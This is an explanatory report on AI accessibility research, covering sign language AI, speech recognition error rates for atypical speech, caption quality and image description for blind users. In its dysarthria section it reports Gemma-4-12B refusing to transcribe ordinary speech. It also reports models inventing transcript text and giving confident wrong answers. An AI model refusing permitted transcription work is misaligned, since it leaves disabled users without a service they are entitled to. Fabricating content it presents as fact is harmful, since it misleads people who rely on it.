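The team has since made much the same criticism of the data in *SignGPT and the Visual Language Toolkit* (Brown, Ranum and colleagues, 2026). They add that live interpreters are likely to overuse stock phrases, and they want the field to use more conversations between fluent deaf signers.

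The obstacle is a shortage of labelled video. The BSL Corpus, which linguists compiled, contains suitable recordings, but only about 15% of the video is labelled. The SignGPT team is therefore building software that suggests where each sign begins and ends, compares the sign with examples in a dictionary, and passes the results to an expert for correction. The team hopes to increase the amount of labelled BSL tenfold, and also intends to record facial movements and pointing.

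Brown and colleagues plan to have qualified deaf translators judge the translations, in addition to using automatic metrics. This would address a major weakness of BLEU-4 scores. As of May 2026, the team had described tools and plans, but not a finished translation system.

The leadership has changed less than the approach to data. The SignGPT project's website, *Building Generative Predictive Transformers for Sign Language*, lists four lead academics and an advisory board that includes the British Deaf Association and the Royal Association for Deaf People. The board oversees ethics and comments on the initial design and on software before its release. Deaf organisations can therefore object, but the website does not mention any power to overrule the researchers.

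Richard Bowden, who leads SignGPT, also leads a newer British-Japanese project worth about £3.5 million that runs until 2031. According to the University of Surrey's *Sign language AI to focus on real Deaf conversations*, a team of deaf and hearing researchers will train systems on deaf people's conversations instead of interpreted signing. Signapse, which began as a University of Surrey start-up, is an industrial partner, so this research could reach public services fairly directly.

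### The case for Deaf leadership

Desai and colleagues want deaf researchers to lead sign language AI by choosing the questions and deciding how to spend the money. They do not think adding a deaf collaborator to every project is enough. In their experience, hearing teams often invite a deaf researcher only after settling on the idea, or even when they are about to write up the results, and by then it is too late to collect different data.

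There are also too few deaf researchers for every project to include one. If every project asks, these researchers may have no time for their own work, and may feel that refusing would harm their community. Careful individual projects also would not guarantee a good direction for the field. Every team could consult a deaf adviser and still work on translation, leaving nobody to study what deaf people would rather have.

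Desai and colleagues therefore ask hearing researchers to give up some of their visible positions and do more supporting work, such as arranging accessibility and promoting deaf researchers' training. They also recommend that all researchers describe their background and how it may have affected their choices. Readers can learn from such a statement that a team has no signers, but the statement won't improve the team's dataset.

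Research funders and policymakers already favour "co-creation", in which intended users help to design a system, but De Meulder thinks that it often serves to win funding. Researchers may call something co-creation when they have only run a user study or collected data, without letting participants question the project's purpose, which critics call "participation washing". De Meulder often finds that she is the only disabled researcher in large research groups on AI and disability. She writes that funders continue to support projects without a deaf principal investigator, and that researchers lament the shortage of deaf colleagues but do little about its causes.

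Desai and colleagues acknowledge that Deaf leadership could also become token participation. Deaf people may remain a minority in the field even if every unfair barrier disappears, and the number of AI projects is growing faster than the number of deaf researchers. Those who become leaders are likely to have more education and better access to written language than most deaf people, as the five reviewers say of themselves. They might overlook late learners of sign language or people with additional disabilities.

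Deaf people also disagree about what to build. The person who hoped that AI would end the need for interpreters would give a research team the opposite instructions from the European Union of the Deaf, which says AI must never replace interpreters. Desai and colleagues ask which deaf researchers should lead and how they should settle disagreements, and admit they do not have full answers.

### Whether Deaf-led projects build different systems

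There is little evidence on this so far. Deaf researchers may have improved ASL Citizen, the dataset that two of the five reviewers helped make, but their involvement did not prevent the exclusions that the reviewers later criticised.

Signapse developed its BSL model with the Royal Association for Deaf People but still used recordings of interpreters. SignGPT has hearing leaders but has moved towards using conversations between deaf people and deaf judges, and its 2026 paper cites Desai and colleagues' review. Deaf critics can apparently influence a project without running it, though SignGPT's team includes sign language linguists who may have reached the same conclusions independently.

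None of these cases compares a Deaf-led project with a similar hearing-led one. A fair comparison would need similar budgets and the same deaf users testing both systems, and there may be too few Deaf-led projects to attempt it yet. Desai and colleagues argue that someone has to make choices, such as whether a larger dataset is worth a poorer match with everyday signing, and that it should be the people who will have to live with the results. They do not base this argument on better scores.

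## Speech recognition: one error rate and one correct transcript

Automatic speech recognition turns speech into text for dictation programs, voice assistants, many live captions, and the apps that some deaf people use in place of interpreters. Researchers usually compare these systems by word error rate (WER), which measures how much a system's output differs from a reference transcript that a person has written or checked. This default assumes that every recording has one correct transcript, which is reasonable for a newsreader with a script but causes trouble when speakers stutter.

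### Counting wrong words

To calculate WER, software lines up the output with the reference and finds the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other:

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Here *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and *N* is the number of words in the reference. Every error counts equally, whether it affects "the" or the name of a medicine. The rate can exceed 100% because a system can insert any number of words.

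Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, describe a two-second recording of a person who stutters. One system's output is "and i got it", and another's is "and i got i i got it". The longer version is a verbatim transcript, which records everything the speaker uttered. The shorter one is an intended transcript, which gives the message without disfluencies such as repetitions and fillers like "um". The two systems score as follows:

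| Output | WER against intended transcript (4 words) | WER against verbatim transcript (7 words) |
|---|---|---|
| "and i got it" | 0% | 3 deletions / 7 = 43% |
| "and i got i i got it" | 3 insertions / 4 = 75% | 0% |

Neither system misheard anything. The choice of reference alone decides which one wins.

Someone dictating an article would prefer the first output, because they would otherwise have to delete the repetitions by hand. A voice assistant also needs only the intended command. A speech therapist would prefer the second output, because it helps show how severe the stutter is and which words trigger it. Verbatim transcripts also suit people who want a record of how they speak.

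Toyin and colleagues reviewed papers from the main speech conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found only one that evaluated systems against both kinds of transcript. Research on stuttered and other atypical speech typically reports a single word error rate, often without saying which kind of transcript was used as the reference. They do not say how many papers they reviewed, so this is a rough picture of the field. They object that choosing one transcript without saying so "hard-codes a normative decision about how a person's speech should be represented".

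### Eleven models ranked twice

To find out how much the choice matters, Toyin and colleagues ran 11 freely available models on 3,430 samples of stuttered speech from interviews in English. They scored every output against both transcripts. The six models that did best on intended transcripts had these results:

| Model | WER, intended | Rank | WER, verbatim | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary | 13.85% | 1 | 21.95% | 2 |
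| Whisper large-v3 | 16.13% | 2 | 25.01% | 3 |
| NVIDIA Transducer | 23.84% | 3 | 28.30% | 6 |
| NVIDIA FastConformer | 25.60% | 4 | 25.49% | 4 |
| NVIDIA CTC | 27.43% | 5 | 17.20% | 1 |
| NVIDIA QuartzNet | 30.75% | 6 | 28.10% | 5 |

A developer who saw only the intended ranking while building a tool for speech therapists would probably overlook NVIDIA CTC, the best model for the job. Most of the other models changed rank much less. Canary and OpenAI's widely used Whisper stayed in the top three, and the bottom three models kept the same order. The usual ranking is therefore a fair guide to which models are poor, but it doesn't help much in choosing among the good ones for a particular use.

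The models' design probably explains much of the difference. Canary and Whisper produce text one piece at a time, using the whole recording and the text they have already produced. This favours fluent sentences, so they tend to drop repetitions. Models trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC) rely mainly on the sound at each moment, so they keep more of the repetitions. NVIDIA models trained on the same data showed the same general pattern, which suggests that data alone cannot explain it. An exception is FastConformer, which also uses CTC but did about equally well on both transcripts.

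Some errors remain whichever reference a researcher uses. One speaker repeated the start of the last word in "i had therapy". Canary transcribed this as "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat" and NVIDIA CTC as "i had the ta the ta they they a rapi", so both missed the word "therapy". Repeated fragments and repeated groups of syllables caused the most errors against both references, and drawn-out sounds caused the fewest.

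### What scoring software removes

Before comparing the two texts, researchers usually run both through a normaliser, a program that removes differences they consider unimportant, such as capital letters. OpenAI supplies two with Whisper. The basic one, which Toyin and colleagues used, removes punctuation and capitals but keeps fillers and repeated words. The English one also standardises numbers and contractions, and it deletes the fillers "hmm", "mm", "mhm", "mmm", "uh" and "um".

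The choice can change a score considerably. Toyin and colleagues gave Whisper a WER of 33% for transcribing "twenty percent environmental" as "20 percent environmental". *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2026) used the English normaliser, so when a speaker read out "ninety-three" and Whisper produced "93", it counted as correct. The English normaliser gives the more sensible result here.

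Deleting fillers is harder to justify for every use. If somebody says "um i uh want to go", the English normaliser gives a transcript with both fillers and a transcript with neither the same error rate of 0%. This is fine for dictation, but a therapist who needs to count hesitations can't use the score to choose between the systems. The normaliser also treats disfluencies inconsistently, because it deletes "um" but not the repeated "i" in "i i want to go".

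Some competitions accept more than one correct transcript. *Speak & Improve Challenge 2025* (2024) makes hesitations and partial words optional when scoring the speech of English learners, so systems are not penalised for including or omitting them. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on disabled people's speech that compared each output with two references, one with disfluencies and one without, and kept the lower WER. The choice of reference affected about 15% of Whisper's outputs, most of which were closer to the reference without disfluencies.

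Such rules avoid penalizing a system for its transcription style, but a person who needs a particular style can't tell from the score whether the system will provide it.

### Slurred and weak speech

Dysarthria is slurred, weak or slow speech that results from impaired muscle control. Its causes include Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy, stroke and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. These conditions can also make typing difficult, so speech recognition is least accurate for some of the people who would benefit most from voice control.

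In September 2025, Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial services on 732 recorded utterances by eight people with dysarthria. Six of the services had these average error rates:

| Service | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI | 1.7% | 18.2% | 51.8% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1.6% | 17.7% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 17.9% | 60.1% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 2.8% | 21.8% | 64.0% |
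| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.3% | 22.5% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6% | 31.6% | 68.8% |

GPT-4o had the lowest error rate for mild dysarthria, but for severe dysarthria its error rate was about eight percentage points higher than AssemblyAI's. A buyer who looked only at results for people with clear speech, or only at an average across all speakers, could therefore choose the wrong service for people with severe dysarthria.

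Even for severe dysarthria alone, few individual attempts come close to the average error rate. Across all eight services, about 10% of transcripts of severely dysarthric speech were perfect, while 28% had a WER of 100% or more. Two speakers in the severe group also had very different average WERs, 49.3% and 77.5%.

Only two speakers had mild dysarthria, two had moderate and four had severe, and the severity labels came from the dataset rather than a standard clinical test. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, and companies have since released newer models. But the rise in errors was so large and so consistent across the eight services that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

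### Limiting extreme errors

Alsayegh and Masood capped the WER of each utterance at 100%, with good reason. When one speaker said an eight-word sentence, Gemini 2.5 Flash got stuck in a loop and produced about 4,019 words. At least 4,011 of these were insertions, so the uncapped WER is more than 50,000%. In an average over 284 utterances, the size of the severe group, that transcript would add about 176 percentage points. With the cap, it adds at most 0.35 points.

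The capped average describes typical performance much better, but it gives the same score to very different failures. An empty transcript has an error rate of 100%, and so does a fluent sentence that has nothing to do with what the person said. When a speaker said "They carried me off on the stretcher", Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a rambling passage in which the speaker claimed to be a veteran. A carer who sees a blank screen knows to ask again, but might believe an invented sentence.

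OpenAI's models failed differently, sometimes producing text in another language. GPT-4o did this for 38 of the 284 utterances from speakers with severe dysarthria, and its smaller version did so for 54. For "Usually minus several buttons", GPT-4o produced "Lygau mae sawl bacyns". A short instruction to transcribe the English speech verbatim greatly reduced this problem, and the full version of the prompt cut GPT-4o's WER for severe dysarthria from 60.1% to 52.9%. Some of the failure was therefore due to a default setting that a developer could quickly change.

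But the same instruction raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's WER for moderate dysarthria from 22.5% to 27.1%. Developers would therefore have to test a prompt with each model and with speakers who resemble their users.

*When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 systems, including several models from 2026, on a larger dataset. Among the systems with no special training for dysarthria, Qwen3-ASR did best, with a WER of 13.4%. Errors again rose sharply with severity, especially for people with cerebral palsy or Down syndrome.

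The low average does not show that newer models can reliably transcribe severely dysarthric speech, because only 21 of the study's 11,218 utterances came from people with severe impairment. If a system got every word of those 21 wrong, its overall WER would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points.

Moure and colleagues also gave ten of the models a description of the speaker's diagnosis and speech to help them interpret the sounds. The description made little difference to some models and made others worse. With it, Gemma-4-12B refused to transcribe about 24% of utterances, compared with 2.4% without it. The model refused 52% of commands for digital assistants, apparently because it treated them as requests to itself.

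### Recording more disabled speakers

A major reason for these failures is a shortage of suitable recordings. Zheng and colleagues report that until 2023, the largest public English dataset suitable for standard tests of dysarthric speech had 22 hours of recordings from 16 people. They also report that between 2008 and 2023, the lowest error rates fell by a factor of three for people with dysarthria and by a factor of five for other speakers, so the relative gap between the groups widened.

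The Speech Accessibility Project set out to provide more data. The University of Illinois recruits participants with help from patient organisations, and the project transcribes their speech and shares it with researchers. For the 2025 competition, it supplied about 415 hours of recordings from 524 people with Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome, ALS, cerebral palsy or the effects of a stroke.

The competition was demanding because the final test set shared no speakers or sentences with the training data. Of the 22 teams that submitted valid results, 12 beat Whisper large-v2, the best model that the organisers had tried without further training. The winning team reduced WER from Whisper's 17.82% to 8.11%. All the leading systems that Zheng and colleagues describe were existing general-purpose models that teams had trained further on the project's recordings.

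Moure and colleagues got a similar result with Voxtral-Small, an openly available model. Further training on recordings from the project cut its WER from 13.9% to 6.7% on speakers who were not in the training data. A weaker model, Gemma-4-E2B, improved from 30.2% to 20.4%.

These large improvements are strong evidence that the original models failed partly because they were trained on too little speech of this kind. A newer general-purpose model does not necessarily help. In the organisers' tests, Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 22.81%, five points worse than the older large-v2. A company that upgraded automatically could have made its product worse for these speakers.

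The new data have gaps too. About 73% of the training speech in the competition came from people with Parkinson's disease, because the project recruited only them when it began recording in 2023. The project collects English speech from the United States, Canada and Puerto Rico. The competition tested research systems, so its results do not show how much ordinary voice assistants have improved, although researchers from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft helped write the report on it.

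*A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* (Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) warns that including people in a dataset is not the same as serving them well. It calls for communities to have more control over the models built from their speech, and cites a Māori project in which the community develops speech recognition for itself. The gains in the Speech Accessibility Project competition show that more data can reduce errors, but not whether speakers would choose the kind of transcript the systems learned to produce.

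### Words that nobody said

Speech recognition systems sometimes produce fluent text with no basis in the recording, which researchers call hallucination. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of Whisper in 2023 on interviews with people who had aphasia and with a comparison group. Aphasia is a language disorder, often caused by a stroke, that makes it harder to express oneself.

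The team ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper twice. They then hand-checked the transcripts that differed between the two runs and contained more words than the speaker had said. Transcripts of 187 recordings, or 1.4%, contained invented text. The rate was 1.7% for people with aphasia and 1.2% for the comparison group. The true rates were probably higher, because this method would miss invented text that was the same in both runs.

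Some of the invented text was harmless repetition, but 38% of the affected transcripts contained violence, false details about people, or phrases that made the speaker sound like a broadcaster. One speaker described a call to the fire department to rescue a man and a cat. Whisper transcribed this correctly and then added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". In another case, it added a question about somebody's handicap to a story about a doctor's appointment.

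Long pauses seem to be part of the cause. On average, 41% of a recording by a person with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the comparison group. Recordings with longer pauses were more likely to produce invented text. Whisper's way of handling silence affects speakers with aphasia more, though its developers may not have had these speakers in mind.

WER makes this problem look small. The recordings averaged about 14 words, so adding ten invented words to 1.4% of transcripts would raise Whisper's overall WER by only about one percentage point. Koenecke and colleagues point out that a reader can usually work out that "orchestra violence" should be "orchestra violins", while an invented sentence gives no such clue. They did not study how transcripts were used in hospitals, courtrooms or job interviews, so the harm they describe there is a plausible risk rather than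 something they observed.

When the team retested the 187 recordings in December 2023, after an update to Whisper, only 12 still resulted in invented text. Nine of the 12 were recordings of people with aphasia, but the numbers are too small to conclude that the update helped them less.

The team ran the same 187 recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, found no comparable invented text, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But the team had chosen the recordings because Whisper had failed on them, which favoured the other services. Those services might have invented text in other recordings.

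Later research has found the problem in other companies' models. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people check transcripts of 3,611 clips from company earnings calls. All seven models tested, including three from NVIDIA, invented text, at rates from 21.4% to 43.8% of clips. The team had chosen clips on which the models disagreed, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday use. The most common inventions were short phrases such as "thank you" and "okay", but a language model used to rate severity classed more than a quarter of each model's inventions as seriously distorting the meaning.

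How often speech recognition models invent text when transcribing ordinary speech depends heavily on the recording. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports rates of about 0.05% or less for recent models on standard Mandarin and English tests, but as much as 0.37% for dialects and 1.8% for people who switched between languages. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) found low rates for two newer models on relatively clean recordings, but up to 20% on noisy telephone calls. The two papers tested different models on different recordings, so their rates are not directly comparable, but both found more invented text in harder conditions.

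Whisper still has difficulty with silence and background noise. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 86.88% on a different test set. Adjusting the model's internal signals reduced that rate to 27.33%, with a small increase in errors on real speech.

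Another approach is to train a model to transcribe verbatim. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a version of Whisper trained this way, produced no harmful invented text on the recordings that Koenecke and colleagues had flagged. It got stuck repeating words on ten of them, but its developers could filter out the repetitions because the repeated words had impossibly short durations.

Repairs to Whisper will not automatically reach the models that depend on it. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that the developers of Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper trained them on Whisper's transcripts, so any defects in those transcripts can spread to the newer models. Such spread is one sign that a failure is more than a glitch. But several repairs have worked well in tests, which suggests that developers can greatly reduce the problem if they look for it separately from WER.

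### What deaf people need from captions

Deaf people use speech recognition both as speakers and as readers. As speakers, they may have accents that are rare in a system's training data, because people who cannot hear their own voices clearly often pronounce sounds or control pitch differently. Results for dysarthria do not show how well systems handle these accents, since deafness does not impair the muscles used in speech. Deafness was not among the five conditions in the Speech Accessibility Project competition. Adapting a system to each person is one possible solution. *EvolveCaptions* (2025) does this during a conversation, and Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026), in *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, report that it can reduce WER.

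Deaf people more often depend on speech recognition to read what hearing people say. Broadcasters increasingly use it instead of trained captioners for live television, and claim it is at least as accurate. Thompson and colleagues, most of whom are deaf or hard of hearing, tested whether WER and two other metrics match viewers' opinions of captions. Their 216 participants were regular caption users, mostly deaf or hard of hearing, who gave 4,832 sets of ratings for clips from American television.

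Each clip came with either the original broadcast captions or automatic ones. The team removed the delay from some versions so that viewers could judge the text alone. A correlation of 0 would mean that a metric had no linear relationship with viewers' ratings, and 1 or −1 would mean a perfect one:

| Metric | Broadcast captions | Automatic captions |
|---|---|---|
| WER | −0.69 | −0.39 |
| ACE2 | −0.63 | −0.29 |
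| NER | 0.65 | 0.38 |

WER and ACE2 have negative correlations because lower scores are better. ACE2 gives more weight to errors in important words. NER requires trained evaluators to judge how serious each error is, and it covers punctuation and labels for speakers and sounds. Regulators in Britain and Canada have adopted NER, but in this test it predicted viewers' ratings no better than WER.

WER was a fairly good guide to the quality of broadcast captions and a weak guide to that of automatic ones. One reason may be that the automatic captions varied less in accuracy, which tends to lower a correlation. But that would not explain why viewers rated the two kinds nearly the same, at 5.09 out of 7 for broadcast captions and 5.20 for automatic ones, when their average WERs were 33.8% and 17.2%. A broadcaster who relied on WER would conclude that the automatic captions were much better.

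Delay mattered far more. Live broadcast captions typically appeared 7 to 12 seconds late, which lowered their average rating from 5.09 to 3.66. A two-second delay lowered the rating of automatic captions from 5.20 to 4.81. Hard-of-hearing viewers, who often listen while they read, disliked the broadcast delay most. One participant would "rather have incomplete captions in sync with the spoken words" than better ones that came late. WER doesn't measure delay, so a caption with every word correct scores 0% even if it appears after the conversation has moved on.

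Under realistic conditions, viewers preferred automatic captions by more than a point, mainly because they arrived sooner. WER does not measure this advantage of speech recognition either. The result may not apply to everyone, because participants were more educated than the American population and 87% described their English as highly proficient. They also rated their own understanding instead of taking a comprehension test.

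Earlier studies disagree about how well WER works for captions. Kafle and Huenerfauth (2017), in *Evaluating the Usability of Automatically Generated Captions*, asked 30 deaf and hard-of-hearing people to judge automatic captions and found that a new metric designed for captions matched their judgments better than WER did. Arroyo Chavez, Feanny and Seita (2024), in *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television*, found only weak correlations between viewers' ratings and four metrics, including WER and ACE2. Thompson and colleagues' study is much larger, so it is better evidence that none of the existing metrics can replace asking viewers.

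### The case for keeping WER

Researchers have kept using word error rate (WER) because it takes little effort to calculate and is easy to check. Anyone with the reference transcript and the system's output can repeat the calculation and see which words the system got wrong. Zheng and colleagues could compare progress since 2008 only because researchers had used the same measure throughout.

The main alternatives to WER are semantic scores, which use language models to estimate how closely two texts agree in meaning. They can correct some of WER's odd results. In the Speech Accessibility Project competition, one speaker asked "how do you spell exercise". The output "how do you feel exercise" had a WER of 20%, while "how to spell exercise" had 40%, although it kept the meaning. The competition's semantic score ordered them more sensibly, giving the first 42% and the second 90%.

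But semantic scores can also miss serious errors. Toyin and colleagues found that the popular BERTScore gave 0.84 out of 1 to "your your bullet" when the speaker had meant "you're a bully". When a speaker said "to callier center", the outputs "to calgary center" and "to cali or centers" both scored 0.86. Someone asking for directions could end up in the wrong city, and the high score would give developers little warning.

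Semantic scores usually rank systems much as WER does. Zheng and colleagues found a correlation of −0.96 between the two measures across 29 systems. Alsayegh and Masood found that only 23 of 1,857 transcripts with a WER of at least 50% had a BERTScore of 70% or more. For dysarthric speech, at least, a high WER nearly always means that much of the message is lost.

Neither WER nor BERTScore reliably detects invented text. Barański and colleagues found invented text in transcripts with a WER as low as 6.25%, and the BERTScores of transcripts with and without it overlapped considerably. Replacing WER with a semantic score would therefore leave one of the most serious problems unsolved.

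The stronger criticism concerns how researchers use word error rate (WER). Toyin and colleagues recommend that every paper on atypical speech say which kind of transcript it aims for. They would report WER against intended transcripts along with a semantic score for dictation, and use verbatim transcripts for clinical work. These changes would require little extra work where both transcripts already exist, but making a second transcript for a large dataset takes time and money.

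Evaluation practice has begun to change for dysarthric speech. Like the 2025 competition, Moure and colleagues used two references, a semantic score and a cap on each utterance's WER. Other researchers may now adopt these rules to make their results comparable. That would be an improvement on a single reference, but a person who stutters still could not learn from the lower of two error rates whether a dictation program will remove repetitions or leave them in.

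## Image description for blind users, built on photographs by sighted people

Blind and low-vision people use AI apps that read out descriptions of what they photograph with a phone, such as a tin, a letter or a room. Microsoft launched one of the best-known apps, Seeing AI, on the iPhone in 2017. Be My Eyes, which connects blind people with sighted volunteers over live video, added an AI describer called Be My AI in 2023. Its users can still call a volunteer, according to SmarterArticles' *When Help Makes Things Up* (2026).

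The models in image description apps learn largely from pictures on the web, which are the default because there are billions of them, many already have captions, and collecting them costs little. But most of them probably come from people who could see what they were photographing and chose which shots to publish.

### Taking photographs without sight

Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, analyse a 2025 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind that included 290 blind and low-vision users of AI image description. Of these, 93% used it to read text and 76% to find out details such as what is in a can. About half used it every day.

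A smaller survey in *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Tang et al., 2026) asked 86 blind and low-vision Americans how they identify household products. About two-thirds said they would mostly or almost always rely on AI alone to read a food label. More than 45% said the same about medication labels, although several AI tools carry warnings against doing so.

A sighted photographer can check on the screen whether the label is in the picture, upright and in focus, but a blind photographer may not know which side of a tin has the label, or that half the brand name is out of frame. Two-thirds of respondents said taking a good photograph was the hardest part of the process. Most needed two or three photographs per product, and almost half said it usually took two to four minutes to get the information they wanted.

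### Whose photographs are in the tests

MS-COCO and Open Images, two of the most common image benchmarks, consist of pictures from the web. VizWiz and ORBIT contain images taken by blind and low-vision people. VizWiz began as an app through which more than 11,000 people sent in photographs with questions about them. For ORBIT, 67 people used their phones to film 486 of their own belongings, first individually and then among other objects.

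Even researchers who had photographs taken by blind people often left out the flawed ones. Garg and colleagues found that earlier work had treated these as edge cases, unusual situations that a system's makers can deal with later. Some researchers sorted them under "other", some excluded them from the analysis, and some left them for future work. The study that introduced captions for VizWiz excluded them.

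The practical reason for leaving out flawed photographs is that if the people labelling a photograph can't agree on what it shows, there is no right answer to score a model against. But blind users often take flawed photographs, so a test without them measures only how well a model works on clear ones. In one study that Garg and colleagues cite, only 46% of 265 VizWiz photographs of medication packages were legible.

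### CLIP on blind users' images

CLIP is a model from OpenAI that other developers have built into systems for captioning, finding objects and generating images, so its weaknesses can spread to all of them. It has two parts, one that converts an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. Training adjusts both parts until an image and its caption produce similar lists. To identify an object, CLIP compares the photograph's list, *u*, with the list for each possible name, *v*, using

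similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

and picks the name with the highest result.

In *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023), Massiceti, Longden and colleagues tested 25 versions of CLIP on two web datasets and on blind users' images from VizWiz and ORBIT. Accuracy averaged 15 percentage points lower on the blind users' images. The gap was 6.7 points for the best version and 22.8 for the worst.

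The four datasets show different objects, so harder objects, rather than worse photographs, could explain some of the gap. To separate the causes, the team estimated the effect of each flaw while holding the others constant. Bad lighting reduced accuracy by 23 points in ORBIT and 8 in VizWiz. An unusual viewpoint reduced it by 9 points in ORBIT and 8 in VizWiz, and blur reduced it by 11 points in ORBIT but only 1 in VizWiz.

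CLIP also had trouble with the objects themselves. Massiceti and colleagues asked it to identify each object by choosing from 20 names. They tested everyday objects, such as keys, and "disability objects", which assist blind people. Some of these, such as guide canes and Braille devices, are used only by blind people.

| Type of object | Accuracy when filmed alone | Accuracy among other things |
|---|---|---|
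| Everyday objects | 58.9% | 50.9% |
| All disability objects | 41.8% | 25.8% |
| Disability objects that only blind people use | 36.5% | 22.6% |

The gap between everyday objects and all disability objects is therefore 17.1 points when the objects are alone and 25.1 points when they are among other things. (The paper's text gives 21.1 points for objects filmed alone, but this matches the average of the two gaps.)

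To find out why, the team searched the captions in three large datasets that developers use to train CLIP and similar models. After adjusting for the number of search terms, they found disability objects 16 to 17 times less often than everyday ones. This may be partly because few people own objects such as Braille displays. Even so, a dataset that represents the web accurately can be a poor basis for an app whose users own these objects.

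More training data raised accuracy for both kinds of object, but the gap between them stayed about the same. One reason may be that much of what a larger web dataset adds is repetition. LAION-2B, one of the three datasets, has seven times as many phrases about physical objects as the smaller LAION-400M, but less than four times as many distinct phrases.

A simpler remedy worked better in some cases. When the researchers gave CLIP five example images of each object, the gap for objects filmed alone shrank from 17.1 points to 2.1. For objects filmed alongside others, it shrank only from 25.1 to 14.6, and even 40 examples did little more. The method also worked far less well for versions of CLIP trained on small datasets. Still, the results are good evidence that developers could fix much of the problem with unfamiliar objects without training a new model, if someone supplies the examples.

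### Clear and flawed photographs of products

Later apps use vision-language models, which take an image and written instructions and reply in whole sentences. Garg and colleagues tested four of these models, including GPT-4.1, on photographs from VizWiz. They chose GPT-4.1 because Seeing AI, Be My AI and ChatGPT all used OpenAI models of that general class.

The team started with 23,431 photographs that crowdworkers had captioned and checked for flaws. They kept those that at least three of five workers could caption, and selected pictures of a single product. Four researchers labelled each product with its type, brand and variety, such as "kidney beans", "Great Value" and "light red". This left 729 clear photographs and 1,130 flawed ones. The researchers judged all 7,436 of the models' captions by hand and accepted only those that got all the important details right.

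| Photographs | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| All flawed | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| One flaw | 460 | 82.8% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 48.3% |
| Several flaws | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

GPT-4.1 got about one in 66 clear photographs wrong, but one in four flawed ones. Testing only on clear photographs would also have given a misleading comparison between models, because Molmo was slightly ahead of Llama on those but eight points behind on flawed ones.

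The models usually recognised the products in clear photographs but had difficulty with bad ones. Gemini described a blurred can of kidney beans as sliced strawberries in syrup. All four models misidentified a badly framed box of Sprite Zero, three of them as Pepsi and one as Dr Pepper. No model recognised a blurred, sideways box of the medicine Mucinex when half of the "M" was out of frame, but three did in a second photograph that included the whole letter.

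Crowdworkers had captioned all of these photographs, and the researchers had confirmed what each product was. The failures are therefore strong evidence that the models, and not just the photographs, need to improve. The failures don't show how often an app fails in daily use, because the researchers left out photographs with mild flaws and photographs that people could not make out. The products were also mostly American, and the models might do worse with brands that rarely appear on English-language websites.

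### Newer models

Image description has improved greatly since the first apps. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 experienced blind and low-vision users a GPT-4o app to use for two weeks. Descriptions of their photographs averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, compared with 1.96 for an older type of model in an earlier study by members of the same team.

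Answers to specific questions were much less reliable. Of the 626 questions participants asked after hearing a description, the app answered 22.2% incorrectly and declined to answer 10.8%. For questions about text and graphics, 34.6% of answers contained an invented detail, such as a dose of 100 mg instead of 200 mg. The app may therefore seem excellent to someone who only wants to know what is on the table, but it could endanger someone checking a prescription.

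GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are several generations old, and the best models of late 2026 would probably do better on Garg and colleagues' photographs. But nobody appears to have published such a test, and research on newer models has mostly used other images. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on scientific figures. Rotating a figure lowered description quality by an average of 19.4 points, while visual noise made almost no difference. That average includes some small and fairly weak models, so the drop for the best ones may be smaller.

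Newer models also differ in how they handle details they can't see. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) tested models with multiple-choice questions about whole photographs and then about enlarged sections of them. If a model was right only with the sections, that suggests the whole photograph had lost the necessary detail. Claude and Gemini models both answered that they could not tell in about half of these cases. But Gemini gave all its remaining wrong answers with high confidence, so 43% to 48% of the cases were confident mistakes, compared with 5% to 9% for Claude.

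The multiple-choice format probably encouraged guessing, since Gemini was much more cautious about printed codes that were too small to read. Even so, a blind user who is told "I can't read the label" can take another photograph, while one who gets a confident wrong answer has no reason to try again.

### Caption scores and blind users' preferences

Researchers often score image descriptions in the same way as translations, by comparing them with references that people have written. Suppose that the reference for a photograph is "a can of sliced pears on a kitchen counter", and two systems produce these captions:

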